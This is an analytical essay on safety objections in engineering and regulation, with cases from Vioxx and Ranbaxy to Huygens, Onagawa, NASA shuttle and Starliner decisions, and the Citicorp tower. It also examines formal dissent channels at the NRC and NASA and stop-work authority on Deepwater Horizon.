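Graham worked in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, which studied drugs already on sale and could advise, but not overrule, the office that approved them. With colleagues at Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital group in California, he studied the records of patients who had taken Vioxx or similar painkillers between 1999 and 2001. The researchers found 8,143 people who had suffered a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, matched each with up to four similar patients who had not, and compared the drugs the two groups had been taking.

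They published the results in *The Lancet* in 2005. The odds of serious heart disease were 59% higher for patients on Vioxx than for those on Celebrex, a rival drug of the same type. At high doses of Vioxx, the odds were about 3.6 times as high, but so few patients took these doses that the true figure could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 10.

The researchers estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Graham told a Senate committee in November 2004 that this range came from applying the risks in two of Merck's trials to national use of the drug. The estimate therefore assumes that ordinary patients faced the same added risk as trial volunteers. Nobody can tell which heart attacks Vioxx caused.

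Graham testified that his managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions before he presented them at a conference in August 2004. One argued that he should drop his recommendation against high doses because the FDA was not considering such a warning. He said a senior manager called the study "a scientific rumor" at a meeting on 22 September. The FDA's leaders denied suppressing his work and said he had bypassed the agency's usual scientific review.

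Eight days after that meeting, Merck withdrew Vioxx because of results from its own trial, APPROVe. Patients taking Vioxx in the trial had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems as those taking a placebo. Graham was right about the hazard, but his objection did not cause the withdrawal. Merck argued that it had behaved responsibly throughout, since it had paid for the trial that settled the question and acted within days of learning the result. It also maintained that controlled trials were more reliable than studies of patient records, such as Graham's.

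The FDA would have prevented only a small share of the cases by heeding Graham at once. His estimate averages between 1,400 and 2,200 cases a month over the 64 months that Vioxx was on sale, so stopping sales in late August 2004 would have prevented perhaps 2,000. Acting on the VIGOR trial in 2000 could have prevented most of the total. In February 2005, after the withdrawal, an FDA advisory committee voted 17 to 15 that Merck should be allowed to sell Vioxx again with restrictions, but the company never did.

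### Invented data at Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy made generic drugs, cheaper copies of medicines whose patents have expired. To sell one, a company must show regulators that the copy delivers as much active ingredient to the blood as the original and remains stable in storage. Reviewers mostly rely on the company's own test results.

*Dirty Medicine*, Katherine Eban's (2013) investigation for *Fortune*, describes how Ranbaxy's new head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked Thakur in 2004 to check whether the company's data were genuine. Thakur's team compared what Ranbaxy had told regulators with the underlying records, and found invented results affecting more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. Kumar presented the findings to a committee of the board late that year. The directors did not report them to the regulators, and Kumar soon resigned. Thakur left in 2005 after the company accused him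 of viewing pornography at work, which he denied.

Their objection had reached people with the authority to act on it, and it was based on documents rather than a forecast. Nobody needed to estimate a small probability of disaster, because invented test results could not justify selling a drug at all. But correcting the results would have meant withdrawing products and admitting fraud to regulators around the world. Thakur wrote to the FDA in August 2005.

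| Date | What followed | Time since Thakur wrote |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | The FDA inspected Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in India. | 6 months |
| June 2006 | It sent the company a warning letter about the plant. | 10 months |
| February 2007 | Federal agents searched Ranbaxy's offices in New Jersey. | 1½ years |
| September 2008 | The FDA blocked imports of more than 30 drugs from two plants. | 3 years |
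| February 2009 | It stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from Paonta Sahib. | 3½ years |
| May 2013 | Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. | 7 years, 9 months |

Ranbaxy pleaded guilty more than eight years after the board committee saw the evidence. It agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties, and Thakur received about $48 million of that under a law that rewards whistleblowers.

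The case took so long partly because an invented result looks much like a real one on paper, so investigators had to find the original records, most of which were in India. The FDA had few inspectors for foreign plants and usually announced its visits there in advance. Prosecutors also needed evidence that would convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt. The FDA could block imports if the drugs merely appeared to violate its standards, and it did so nearly five years before the plea. By then, three years had passed since Thakur's first message, and the agency continued to approve Ranbaxy drugs from other plants. Nobody has established how many patients the company's products harmed.

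### When going to the regulator works

Under the law, Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market by sending Merrell a letter listing what was missing from its application, and Merrell then had to fill the gaps. Withdrawing an approved drug normally required notice and a hearing, and convicting a company required much stronger proof. An employee who takes a concern to a regulator is therefore most likely to be heeded while the regulator can still refuse approval.

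Thalidomide's makers had people who could have warned Kelsey. If someone at Grünenthal had told the FDA about the neuritis in September 1960, she would not have had to come across it in a medical journal months later. But Kelsey could pursue such a warning only because Merrell needed the FDA's clearance. If a company can release a product without anyone's permission, a regulator who receives the same warning has no approval to withhold.

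## Cases where the objection prevailed, or was overruled without harm

Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide because the law gave her agency that power, but most engineers have to persuade someone. In a few cases where they succeeded, or where managers overruled them and nothing went wrong, the evidence is good enough to trace the objection to its outcome. Several of these cases come from space agencies, which document their disputes unusually well, so the cases are not a fair sample of objections that prevailed.

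### The Huygens radio link

NASA's Cassini spacecraft left Earth for Saturn in October 1997 carrying Huygens, a European Space Agency (ESA) probe. Huygens was to parachute through the atmosphere of Titan, Saturn's largest moon, for about two and a half hours. It was too small to transmit to Earth, so Cassini would have one chance to receive its data while flying past, and would relay them later.

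Before launch, managers rejected a proposal to test the radio link with fully realistic signals. The test would have meant taking some of the equipment apart and recertifying the spacecraft at great expense. Claudio Sollazzo, who managed Huygens's operations from Darmstadt, Germany, still worried about the missing test. In January 1998 he asked Boris Smeds, an ESA radio engineer, to design one that could run during the journey, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How a Swedish engineer saved a once-in-a-lifetime mission to Titan* (2004). The existing plan was to send Cassini a plain carrier wave, the radio equivalent of a steady tone. Smeds wanted to add simulated data and imitate the whole descent.

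The mission committee rejected Smeds's version as unnecessary. Some people within ESA also opposed it, and Smeds recalled in ESA's *Modest hero sparks team response* (2005) that they called it too complex. He then found that NASA's ground stations, which he knew from an earlier rescue of a solar observatory, already had almost all the equipment he needed. Six months later he resubmitted the plan with support from Sollazzo and the project scientist, Jean-Pierre Lebreton. This time the committee agreed because the test was now easy, according to The Space Review's *How Huygens avoided disaster*, although almost nobody else thought it was worth doing.

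Smeds ran the test from a NASA antenna in California on 3 and 4 February 2000. Cassini was 430 million kilometres away, and each signal took 48 minutes to get there and back. The carrier wave returned clearly, but the simulated data were garbled. Increasing the signal's power improved the data at first, then made them worse. That evening Smeds began to suspect the Doppler effect, which raises the pitch of an approaching siren. The next day he cut each step of the official test from five minutes to two. When he used the time saved to send a signal without any Doppler shift, the data improved at once.

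Cassini and Huygens would approach each other at about 5.5 kilometres per second, which would compress the signal. Alenia Spazio, the Italian company that built the radio link, had allowed for the higher frequency of the carrier wave but not for the data arriving slightly faster. The difference was about 19 parts per million, or one extra bit about every six seconds at Huygens's rate of 8,192 bits per second. But the receiver couldn't adjust to it, so it would have divided the signal into bits at the wrong places. A small change to the receiver's settings would have fixed the fault before launch, but nobody could change that part of its software afterwards.

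Some of Smeds's colleagues thought his test equipment was to blame. He reproduced the fault on the ground with an exact duplicate of Huygens, and by September he and his allies had convinced ESA. ESA's *Huygens communications link enquiry board report* (2000) also describes ground tests that confirmed the fault. In a further in-flight test in February 2001, the fault behaved as the engineers expected.

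The enquiry board found that nobody had written down what the radio link needed to cope with the Doppler effect, and that there was "not a single recorded question raised on the subject" in any review before launch. NASA's specialists thought they would have noticed the flaw immediately if they had seen the design. But Alenia regarded their laboratory as a competitor and kept the design confidential, and NASA did not think it worth signing an agreement to see it. Managers had therefore declined a test that would have revealed the flaw, but they had not ignored a warning about it, because nobody suspected it was there.

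A joint task force of 40 people spent the first half of 2001 looking for a remedy. They proposed that Cassini pass Titan at a distance of 60,000 kilometres instead of 1,200. Cassini would then move mostly across the line between it and Huygens, which would reduce the Doppler shift. The heads of science at both agencies approved the plan, according to ESA (2001). Cassini could fly the new route because precise navigation had left it with spare fuel. The engineers also arranged to warm Huygens before its descent, which lowered its data rate.

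Huygens landed on 14 January 2005. One of its two radio channels returned all the data planned for the mission, but the other returned nothing because of an unrelated operating mistake. In *Huygens Radio Link In-Flight Performance* (2005), mission engineers Pérez-Ayúcar, Couzin and colleagues estimated that the receiver flaw would otherwise have destroyed up to 80–90% of the data.

This is about as strong as evidence for a prevented failure gets. Engineers reproduced the fault repeatedly, and Robert Mitchell, NASA's program manager for Cassini, said the simpler test would never have found it. Someone else might have found the problem in the remaining five years, but a later discovery would have left less time to redesign the route. The fault threatened a mission worth about $300 million, but no human lives.

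Smeds claimed only that nobody had shown the receiver would work, which was much easier to defend than a claim that it was faulty. He also had reason to expect trouble in general, having helped several earlier missions recover from communications problems. Rodney Rocha's request for pictures of *Columbia*'s wing was similar, but Rocha had days to get an answer, while Smeds could return six months later with a cheaper plan. NASA was also unusually willing to listen by 2000, having lost two Mars probes the year before. Mitchell said he needed no persuading that the problem was real.

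### Onagawa and Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off northeastern Japan sent a tsunami about 13 metres high into two nuclear plants. Three reactors melted down at Tokyo Electric's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant, 60 kilometres closer to the epicentre, shut down safely. *Why You Haven’t Heard About Onagawa Nuclear Power Station* (Ryu and Meshkati, 2014) attributes the difference to the two companies' attitudes to safety, and gives much of the credit to Yanosuke Hirai, a civil engineer and former vice president of Tohoku Electric.

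Onagawa's buildings stand on ground 14.8 metres above the reference sea level. According to The Mainichi Daily News' *Onagawa nuke plant saved from tsunami by one man's strength, determination* (2012), Hirai was apparently the only person on the project to press for that height. Many colleagues thought 12 metres was enough and derided his figure as excessive, but he prevailed through his authority and drive. In a letter to The Japan Times, *Onagawa a reason for trust* (2012), a member of an international team that had inspected the plant also traced the plant's concern with safety to Hirai in 1968.

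Tohoku Electric engineers Sasagawa and Hirata (2012) give a different account in *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant*, which does not mention Hirai. They write that the company had already judged a height of around 15 metres best when it set up a committee of nine experts in July 1968. The experts noted that earthquakes farther south, like those of 869 and 1611, might produce higher waves at Onagawa than the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933, and concluded that about 15 metres would be enough.

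Both accounts could be true, because Hirai may have won the argument inside the company before the committee reported. But the version that credits him alone appeared in a newspaper a year after the disaster, when everyone knew he had been right. It is fairly certain that caution about the site saved the plant, but less certain that Hirai's objection produced that caution.

Obonai and Watanabe (2015) report in *Onagawa nuclear power station which have overcome the 3.11 earthquakes and tsunami* that the earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre. The site therefore stood at about 13.8 metres when the tsunami arrived, less than a metre above the water. If the company had chosen 12 metres, the ground would have sunk to 11, and the sea would have risen about two metres above the site.

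Nobody in 1970 could have known the margin would be so narrow. Tohoku Electric expected a tsunami of about three metres at the time, so its site looked almost five times as high as necessary. The company raised its estimate to 9.1 metres in 1987, after its staff looked for traces of the 869 tsunami and simulated the 1611 tsunami, and to 13.6 metres in 2002. The Japan Times' *Onagawa plant safety inadequate* (April 2011) reported that the wave had far exceeded the highest level anticipated. That description fits the 9.1 metres in the company's licence applications but not its internal 2002 estimate.

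High ground alone was not enough. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) compares the plants the tsunami hit, including Fukushima Daini, Tokyo Electric's second plant on the same coast.

| | Onagawa | Fukushima Daiichi | Fukushima Daini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tsunami the company expected | 13.6 m | 6.1 m | 5.0 m |
| Tsunami in 2011 | 13 m | 13 m | 9 m |
| Height of the ground | 14.8 m | 10–13 m | 12 m |
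| Outside power lines lost | 4 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| Emergency generators lost | 2 of 8 | 12 of 13 | 9 of 12 |

Onagawa lost two generators because seawater broke a cover in a pump room, ran along a tunnel for pipes and cables, and flooded the generators' cooling pumps. Obonai and Watanabe put the surviving power supply first among the reasons the reactors cooled down safely. Fukushima Daini lost most of its generators although its ground was higher than the wave, and it too avoided a meltdown with one outside power line still working. Onagawa also had channels that stored about 40 minutes of cooling water, which the pumps needed when the sea fell below the intakes for several minutes. The Mainichi Daily News credits Hirai with that precaution as well.

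At Fukushima Daiichi, by contrast, Tokyo Electric cut a natural bluff from 35 metres down to 10 in 1967 to save construction costs and make it easier to move equipment. In 2008 its engineers used a government assessment of earthquake risk to calculate that a tsunami could reach about 15.7 metres at the site. They took the figure to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear manager, who decided to have a civil engineering society study the method before the company built anything. Tokyo Electric had built no defences against such a wave by March 2011.

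The two plants had the same regulator, reactors of a similar type and waves of about the same height, yet the people who feared a large tsunami got their way at only one. But they were asking for different things. Tohoku Electric was choosing a height for a plant it had yet to build, while Tokyo Electric's engineers were in effect asking for expensive work on reactors that had run for decades. Hirai was also a former vice president, while the engineers who reported the 15.7 metres needed approval from managers above them.

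The two sites also had different tsunami histories. Onagawa lies near the Sanriku coast, where the 1896 tsunami reached 38 metres in places and killed 22,000 people, so the danger was hard for a company building there to overlook. Fukushima is farther south and had no comparable disaster in living memory, although a large tsunami had struck part of its coast in 1677.

It is also uncertain whether heeding the engineers in 2008 would have prevented the meltdowns. Tokyo Electric had less than three years before the tsunami, and a sea wall might not have been ready. The company later argued that a wall based on the engineers' calculation would have been in the wrong place, because they had predicted the highest water at the southern end of the site, while the 2011 wave came over the eastern side. Sealing doors and putting spare generators on higher ground would have been quicker. Synolakis and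 Kânoğlu think simple steps would have given the plant a chance to shut down safely. A Tokyo court accepted a similar argument in 2022, when it ordered former executives to pay damages to the company in a suit brought by shareholders, but a higher court reversed the ruling in 2025.

Ryu and Meshkati are right that Tokyo Electric handled its tsunami estimates badly. They cite the Japanese parliament's investigators, who found that the company had used "delaying tactics", including alternative studies and lobbying. They are less convincing when they blame the company's complacency on its monopoly, because Tohoku Electric also had a regional monopoly. In The Conversation's *10 years after Fukushima, safety is still nuclear power's greatest challenge*, Meshkati and Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who led the parliamentary investigation, also blame lax regulation. Lax regulation may help explain the accident,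 but it doesn't explain why Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant escaped one, since both companies had the same regulator.

### Overruled on STS-121

After the loss of *Columbia*, NASA gave its engineering and safety staff more independence from the shuttle program. In June 2006 managers met to decide whether to launch STS-121, the second flight after the accident. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching. They feared that foam from the small ramps covering brackets on the fuel tank would break off and strike the orbiter. NASA had removed a larger foam ramp that had shed debris in 2005, but it had not yet redesigned the smaller ones.

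The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled Scolese and O'Connor. He argued that waiting would create schedule pressure later by squeezing too many flights into the years before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. If foam damaged the orbiter, the crew could shelter on the space station until a rescue shuttle came. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that the crew had this refuge and did not take their objection further. The dispute was therefore mainly about the risk to the shuttle rather than the crew, and Griffin gave his reasons openly. The shuttle launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July.

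An outcome like this is very weak evidence that the objectors were too cautious, though people often take it as proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the objectors put the chance of losing the shuttle at 1 in 50 and the administrator puts it at 1 in 500. The chance of a safe flight is then 98% on the objectors' estimate and 99.8% on the administrator's. An outsider who thought the two estimates equally likely to be right before the flight should still give the objectors a 49.5% chance of being right after the shuttle lands safely.

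It would take about 127 safe flights in a row to make the administrator's estimate ten times as likely as the objectors', and the whole shuttle program had only 135 flights. A single loss would make the objectors' estimate ten times as likely as the administrator's. Managers who treat each safe return as strong evidence against the objectors will therefore dismiss them far too soon, as NASA did with the O-rings and the foam.

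Engineers can learn much more by inspecting the returned vehicle. Damage that the design did not allow for is evidence even when everyone survives, and so is the absence of damage that engineers had predicted. NASA redesigned the ramps after STS-121, so it did not treat the safe landing as settling the question.

### STS-119: waiting for a test

After a space shuttle flight in November 2008, technicians found that a piece had broken off one of the valves that control the flow of hydrogen gas from the shuttle's engines back to its fuel tank. The flight had ended safely, but engineers worried that on the next one, STS-119, a fragment might puncture a pipe and let hydrogen escape.

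NASA had planned to launch STS-119 in February 2009. Managers postponed it while engineers studied the valves, and a meeting on 20 February lasted more than 13 hours. Some specialists still thought they did not understand the risk well enough, and the managers agreed to wait. Over the following weeks engineers fired fragments at pipes, modelled how a broken piece would travel and improved a method for finding tiny cracks in the valves. The shuttle launched with inspected valves on 15 March and returned safely.

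The delay lasted about a month. Nobody can show that it prevented an accident, because nobody knows whether another valve would have broken or whether the fragment would have gone through the pipe. But the managers did not need to know that to justify the delay, because a month's work could greatly reduce their uncertainty.

NASA decided the two shuttle disputes differently partly because the 2006 objection would have taken more work and time to resolve. In 2009 the engineers could propose a short series of tests with a likely end date. In 2006 the objectors wanted NASA to redesign part of the tank, and Griffin believed the delay would create risks of its own.

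### Starliner and Artemis II

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station in June 2024 on a test flight planned to last about eight days. Helium leaked from its propulsion system, and five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station. The crew docked after engineers recovered four of the thrusters. Through early summer, NASA and Boeing expected the astronauts to come home in the capsule.

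Engineers then fired a thruster on the ground in New Mexico in a pattern like the one used in flight. They found that heat could make a Teflon seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant. Boeing believed that the thrusters would work well enough for the return. Some NASA specialists doubted that anyone could predict how the thrusters would behave, and on 24 August the agency decided to bring the capsule back without its crew. The administrator, Bill Nelson, referred to *Challenger* and *Columbia* when he announced the decision. Starliner landed safely in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

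Like the landing of STS-121, the empty capsule's landing shows little about the size of the risk. The capsule would probably have brought the crew home alive, but the doubters could still have been right to refuse. One of its other thrusters also failed on the way down, which slightly supports their case. NASA's investigation, published in February 2026, classed the flight as a mishap of the most serious kind. Although NASA had made the cautious decision, its investigators criticized leaders' decisions as well as the hardware, and they described arguments over the crew's return that had become unprofessional.

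The tests in New Mexico explained part of the problem but left the prediction uncertain, so they did not settle the dispute as Smeds's test had. It was easier for NASA to heed the doubters because SpaceX had another capsule available. NASA could wait without stranding anyone, although the astronauts' planned eight-day stay lasted more than nine months.

NASA went ahead with Artemis II over an objection. An earlier Orion capsule had returned from an uncrewed trip around the Moon in December 2022 with pieces missing from its heat shield in more than 100 places. NASA's engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it as the capsule dipped into the atmosphere, rose again and then descended. They decided to fly astronauts with a shield of the same material but change the re-entry path.

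Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield expert, argued publicly that NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to risk a crew. He had left the agency in 2019, so his campaign was not strictly internal dissent. The new administrator, Jared Isaacman, arranged a January 2026 meeting where Camarda could question NASA's engineers and examine their work. Camarda was not persuaded, but Isaacman kept to the plan. The crew flew around the Moon in April 2026 and landed safely.

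NASA had taken the hazard seriously enough to spend about two years on tests and alter the flight. But Camarda questioned how well NASA understood the hazard, and one successful re-entry cannot show that its understanding was sound. Comparing the shield's condition with the engineers' predictions would test his claim better than the crew's survival does.

### The Citicorp tower

Doubt about a prevented disaster can also grow with time. William LeMessurier was the structural engineer of the Citicorp tower, a 59-storey building in Manhattan that opened in 1977. It stands on tall columns at the middle of each side, not at the corners. In 1978 a student's questions led him to recheck how the building would behave in diagonal winds. He calculated that they would increase the force in some of the steel braces by 40%. The increase was 160% at joints that he had originally intended the builders to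 weld, but that they had bolted.

LeMessurier estimated that if a power cut disabled the device that steadied the tower, a storm strong enough to bring down the building would occur about once every 16 years. He told the architect, the insurers and Citicorp, which agreed to repairs within days. Welders worked at night through the late summer and autumn to strengthen the joints. The public learned the full story only in 1995.

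For years, engineering ethics teachers used LeMessurier's case as an example of honesty averting a catastrophe. Engineers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, later reanalyzed a building of this shape with modern wind-tunnel data and found that winds hitting one face squarely stressed the structure more than diagonal winds. If they are right, LeMessurier was mistaken about the diagonal winds that alarmed him most, and he may have greatly overstated the danger.

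LeMessurier still had good reason to have the tower repaired, because the bolted joints were weaker than welded ones and he had to decide with the calculations he had. Even if his estimate was 50 times too high, the yearly chance of collapse would have been about 1 in 800, which is high for an occupied skyscraper in a crowded city. But we can't be certain that his objection prevented a disaster. It is also an unusual case of dissent, because he was questioning his own work and had more authority on the subject than anyone he needed to persuade.

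### What the heeded cases share

The clearest feature these cases share is a test or calculation that could change a sceptic's mind. Smeds could show his colleagues garbled data, then reproduce it on a duplicate of the probe. The STS-119 engineers could fire fragments at pipes, and LeMessurier could give others his figures to check. Thiokol's engineers had no such evidence on the night before *Challenger*'s launch, and Rocha's managers refused him the pictures that might have provided it.

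A test is useful only if there is time to run it. Cassini had years of flight ahead, a shuttle on the ground could wait a month at modest cost, and the Starliner crew could wait somewhere safe. Having enough time is partly luck, but engineers can gain some by objecting early, as the people who chose Onagawa's site did while the plant was still being planned.

The third feature is a senior sponsor. Sollazzo and Lebreton backed Smeds when the committee did not. Hirai and LeMessurier were senior enough not to need a sponsor. On STS-119, the managers running the review took the specialists' doubts seriously enough to stop. Rank is not sufficient, though. Scolese and O'Connor had it, but the one person above them disagreed.

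These features come from a few cases that people remember because they ended well or became controversial, so they are plausible conditions rather than proven causes. Onagawa is an exception to the first, since no test in 1968 could have settled how high a wave would come in 2011, and the company chose a generous margin instead. At Starliner, a spare capsule partly substituted for a decisive test.

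Asking for more study can also defeat an objection. Tokyo Electric's managers asked for it in 2008, and NASA's managers did in February 2009. NASA's study protected the crew because the shuttle stayed on the ground until the engineers had finished, whereas Tokyo Electric kept the Fukushima reactors running in the meantime.

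## Formal rights to object and how they have been used

Boris Smeds got his radio test because two influential colleagues backed him and he could ask again six months later. Some organizations have tried to make objectors less dependent on luck and sponsors by giving them formal rights. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, managers must answer a formal objection in writing. NASA lets some of its engineers report to senior management without going through the projects they check. On many oil rigs any worker may stop a job, and in many industries the law forbids retaliation against objectors. It is hard to tell how often these rights change a decision, because the organizations that grant them seldom keep track.

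### Objecting at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

NRC staff have two formal dissent channels, one for drafts and one for positions the agency has already adopted.

NRC staff can object to a draft document through the non-concurrence process. Before a manager signs the document, staff who helped to write or review it record whether they concur. Those who disagree can refuse to concur and give their reasons on a form. The employee's supervisor adds a view, and the NRC then adds its evaluation and final position. At the end, the employee ticks a box to show the outcome. The form in NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* includes an option for people who agreed with some changes to the document but still do not concur. The manager can sign the document even if an employee refuses to concur.

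An NRC employee who disagrees with an established agency position can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) under a directive revised in July 2023 (NRC, 2023). The employee should first try to settle the matter informally. If that fails, he or she submits a statement of the agency's position, what is wrong with it, how serious the danger is and what the agency should do instead.

| Step | Who acts | Target in business days |
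|---|---|---|
| Screening | The manager of the dissent program | 10 |
| Attempt at an informal settlement | The objector and the official who will decide | 10 |
| Appointment of a panel | Program officials, the deciding official and the objector | 10 |
| Review and report | The panel, normally three people | 75 |
| Decision with written reasons | Normally the director of the office that issued the position | 30 |

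The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) process for handling a differing professional opinion (DPO) should take 135 business days. A dissatisfied employee then has 15 business days to appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. The appeal should take no more than another 77 business days, and its outcome is final. Contractors can file a DPO but cannot appeal.

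Several rules protect the objector from a biased hearing. The panel's chair normally comes from another office and cannot be the objector's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. If the objector proposes panel members, one of them normally serves on it. The panel asks the objector to agree on a summary of the issues, and it should ignore the objector's motives. But its report does not bind the director, who usually runs the office that the objector thinks made the mistake. The disputed position normally stays in force during the review, although senior managers can act sooner if the danger looks immediate.

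### What nobody counts

The NRC (2014) reported that its staff had filed 28 differing professional opinions (DPOs) since 2004, fewer than three a year at an agency that makes thousands of regulatory decisions annually. The agency had decided 24 of them, and staff had withdrawn one.

There seems to be no public count of how many of the 24 decisions at least partly favored the objector. According to The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky*, the NRC, unlike the State Department, publishes information on how dissents end. An outsider could try to count outcomes from the published files, but NRC managers decide which closed files to release, so the count might be biased.

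The NRC has also not judged its channels by whether they change decisions. Harrison (2018) interviewed senior managers, objectors and outside groups for an internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*. Many agreed that the NRC would keep both channels even if no objection ever changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal way to state their views and get a response. Harrison also found that NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration measured their channels only through staff surveys.

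He warned against judging the channels by the number of filings, which can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Staff also settle many disagreements in ordinary discussion, and nobody can count those. The channels may have most of their effect in these discussions, because a manager who knows that a subordinate could start a 27-week review has a reason to compromise.

In one DPO, the objector won much of the argument but did not get the decision changed. The NRC had allowed a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona to run for up to 62 days with a broken emergency diesel generator. The owner's risk assessment assumed that all the remaining emergency equipment would work perfectly during that time. The panel found this assumption unrealistic and contrary to what the NRC had long expected, according to *NRC’s Decision Making* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticizes the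 agency. Even a favourable answer would probably have come too late for that reactor, because 62 days is less than a third of the time the 2023 directive allows for a decision.

In March 2026 the NRC revised both channels. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reported that the agency wanted to spend much less time on each objection, as part of a wider effort to license reactors faster. Faster answers would help in a case like Palo Verde's if reviewers still have time to find a bad assumption.

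### What happened to NRC staff who objected

In a 1994 survey, 25% of NRC staff who responded thought the climate for filing a differing professional opinion was favourable, and some called filing "suicidal to your career". The share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, with little change after 2009. These figures come from a staff study of reprisals, released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

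In a 2015 survey, about 62% of employees said they would be willing to use one of the two channels, and about 15% said they would not. Most of those who were unwilling feared negative consequences. Few respondents had ever filed an objection, so the survey mainly measured their expectations.

About three quarters of Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employees who had filed objections said they had received poor performance reviews, according to a 2014 report covered by Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). In the same report, 63% said they had been excluded from work, and only 32% felt that the agency had fully considered their views. An NRC spokesman replied that objections did not always end badly and pointed out that the head of the risk analysis division had once filed one.

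These percentages describe a small group, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The NRC blacked out the corresponding figures when it released its 2018 study, because so few people had filed that the numbers might have identified them. Its inspector general had found in 2010 that several employees got lower ratings immediately after a non-concurrence, but could not show that the objection was the cause. A bad relationship with a supervisor could lead to both an objection and a low rating. The 2018 study found only about five reports of reprisal in three years, but warned that staff might be afraid to report reprisals.

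*NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) treats the study as proof that staff were afraid to speak up, but the study concluded that its data did not establish this. The study's author had managed both dissent channels for years, so she had no obvious reason to exaggerate their faults. The evidence is strong enough to show that many objectors believed they had suffered for objecting. That belief can deter colleagues whether or not it is true.

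### NASA after *Columbia*

At NASA before 2003, the people responsible for a project's schedule could also waive its safety requirements, as Lawrence Mulloy had done for the boosters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the weaknesses of the *Challenger*-era "silent safety" system, which had lacked staff, independence and authority, had persisted. The board said it had expected to find a vigorous safety organization.

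The Board recommended that NASA set up a technical authority, an engineering chain of command with its own power of approval, to be responsible for technical requirements and decide on all waivers. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A project manager could then no longer waive a requirement alone or cut the budget of an engineer who insisted on it.

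NASA now has three such lines, for engineering, safety and health. Its rules require it to fund the people in them independently of the projects they oversee. They are still NASA employees paid from NASA's budget, so they are not independent of the agency. In 2017 NASA began reviewing whether the arrangement met the Board's intent. The review included the sources and amounts of funding (NASA, 2018).

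Any team member can also file a "formal dissent", which NASA called a "dissenting opinion" until it changed the name (NASA, 2020). NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* requires the objector to have a sound rationale, to think the matter important enough for higher management to review, and to ask specifically for the dissent to be recorded. Preferring another method is not enough. The two sides write down the facts they agree on and their competing positions, then take the dispute to the next level of management. If it isn't settled at a lower level, the administrator decides.

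Under the rules, the parties should settle a dispute before the work goes ahead, if possible. But a project manager may proceed at his or her own risk before it is settled, after telling the next level up. Formal dissent therefore guarantees that senior people hear of a dispute, which did not happen before *Challenger*'s last launch, but it doesn't by itself stop the work.

After a dispute in 2003 over whether to send a crew to the space station, Harold Gehman, the Board's chairman, said he wanted such a procedure because he was worried about what would happen once cost and schedule pressures returned. "I don't think we want to rely upon the intervention of management," he told Congress, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. NASA's training slides mention numerous dissents that led to safety improvements, but they do not give the number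 that failed. Even the most senior dissenters can be overruled, as when NASA launched STS-121 over the objections of its chief engineer and head of safety.

### Why nobody stopped work on Deepwater Horizon

Stop-work authority is in principle the strongest of these rights, because any worker can use it immediately and without permission. Everyone aboard the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling the Macondo well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, had this authority on 20 April 2010, when the well blew out and explosions killed 11 workers and injured 17.

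The crew was preparing to leave the well and tested whether the cement at the bottom had sealed it. They reduced the pressure on the well and watched whether it rose again. The pressure in the drill pipe rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch, a sign that oil or gas was getting in, but a second line into the same well showed no flow. The men on the rig discussed the conflicting readings and accepted a colleague's theory that the one from the drill pipe was harmless. At about 8 p.m. they judged the test a success and began replacing the heavy drilling mud with seawater, which was too light to hold the oil and gas down. The rig exploded less than two hours later.

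The presidential commission that investigated the spill found that the theory was wrong and that the crew had no written procedure for interpreting the test. This largely explains why nobody used the authority to stop work. The crew paused to discuss the strange reading, but once they had convinced themselves that the well was sealed, they saw no reason to stop. A right to stop work does not help people recognize a hazard in the first place.

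Fear may also have contributed. In a survey a few weeks before the accident, 46% of responding crew members thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The well was also weeks behind schedule, so further delay would have been unwelcome. But no inquiry identified a worker who knew the test had failed and kept quiet out of fear.

When every worker has the authority to stop a job, any of them can be blamed for letting it continue. A 2011 federal inquiry into the Macondo blowout listed the crew's failure to stop work among the contributing causes. Prosecutors charged BP's two supervisors on the rig with manslaughter but later dropped the charges. The Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) has a section on how stop-work authority, by then mandatory offshore, affected workers' liability.

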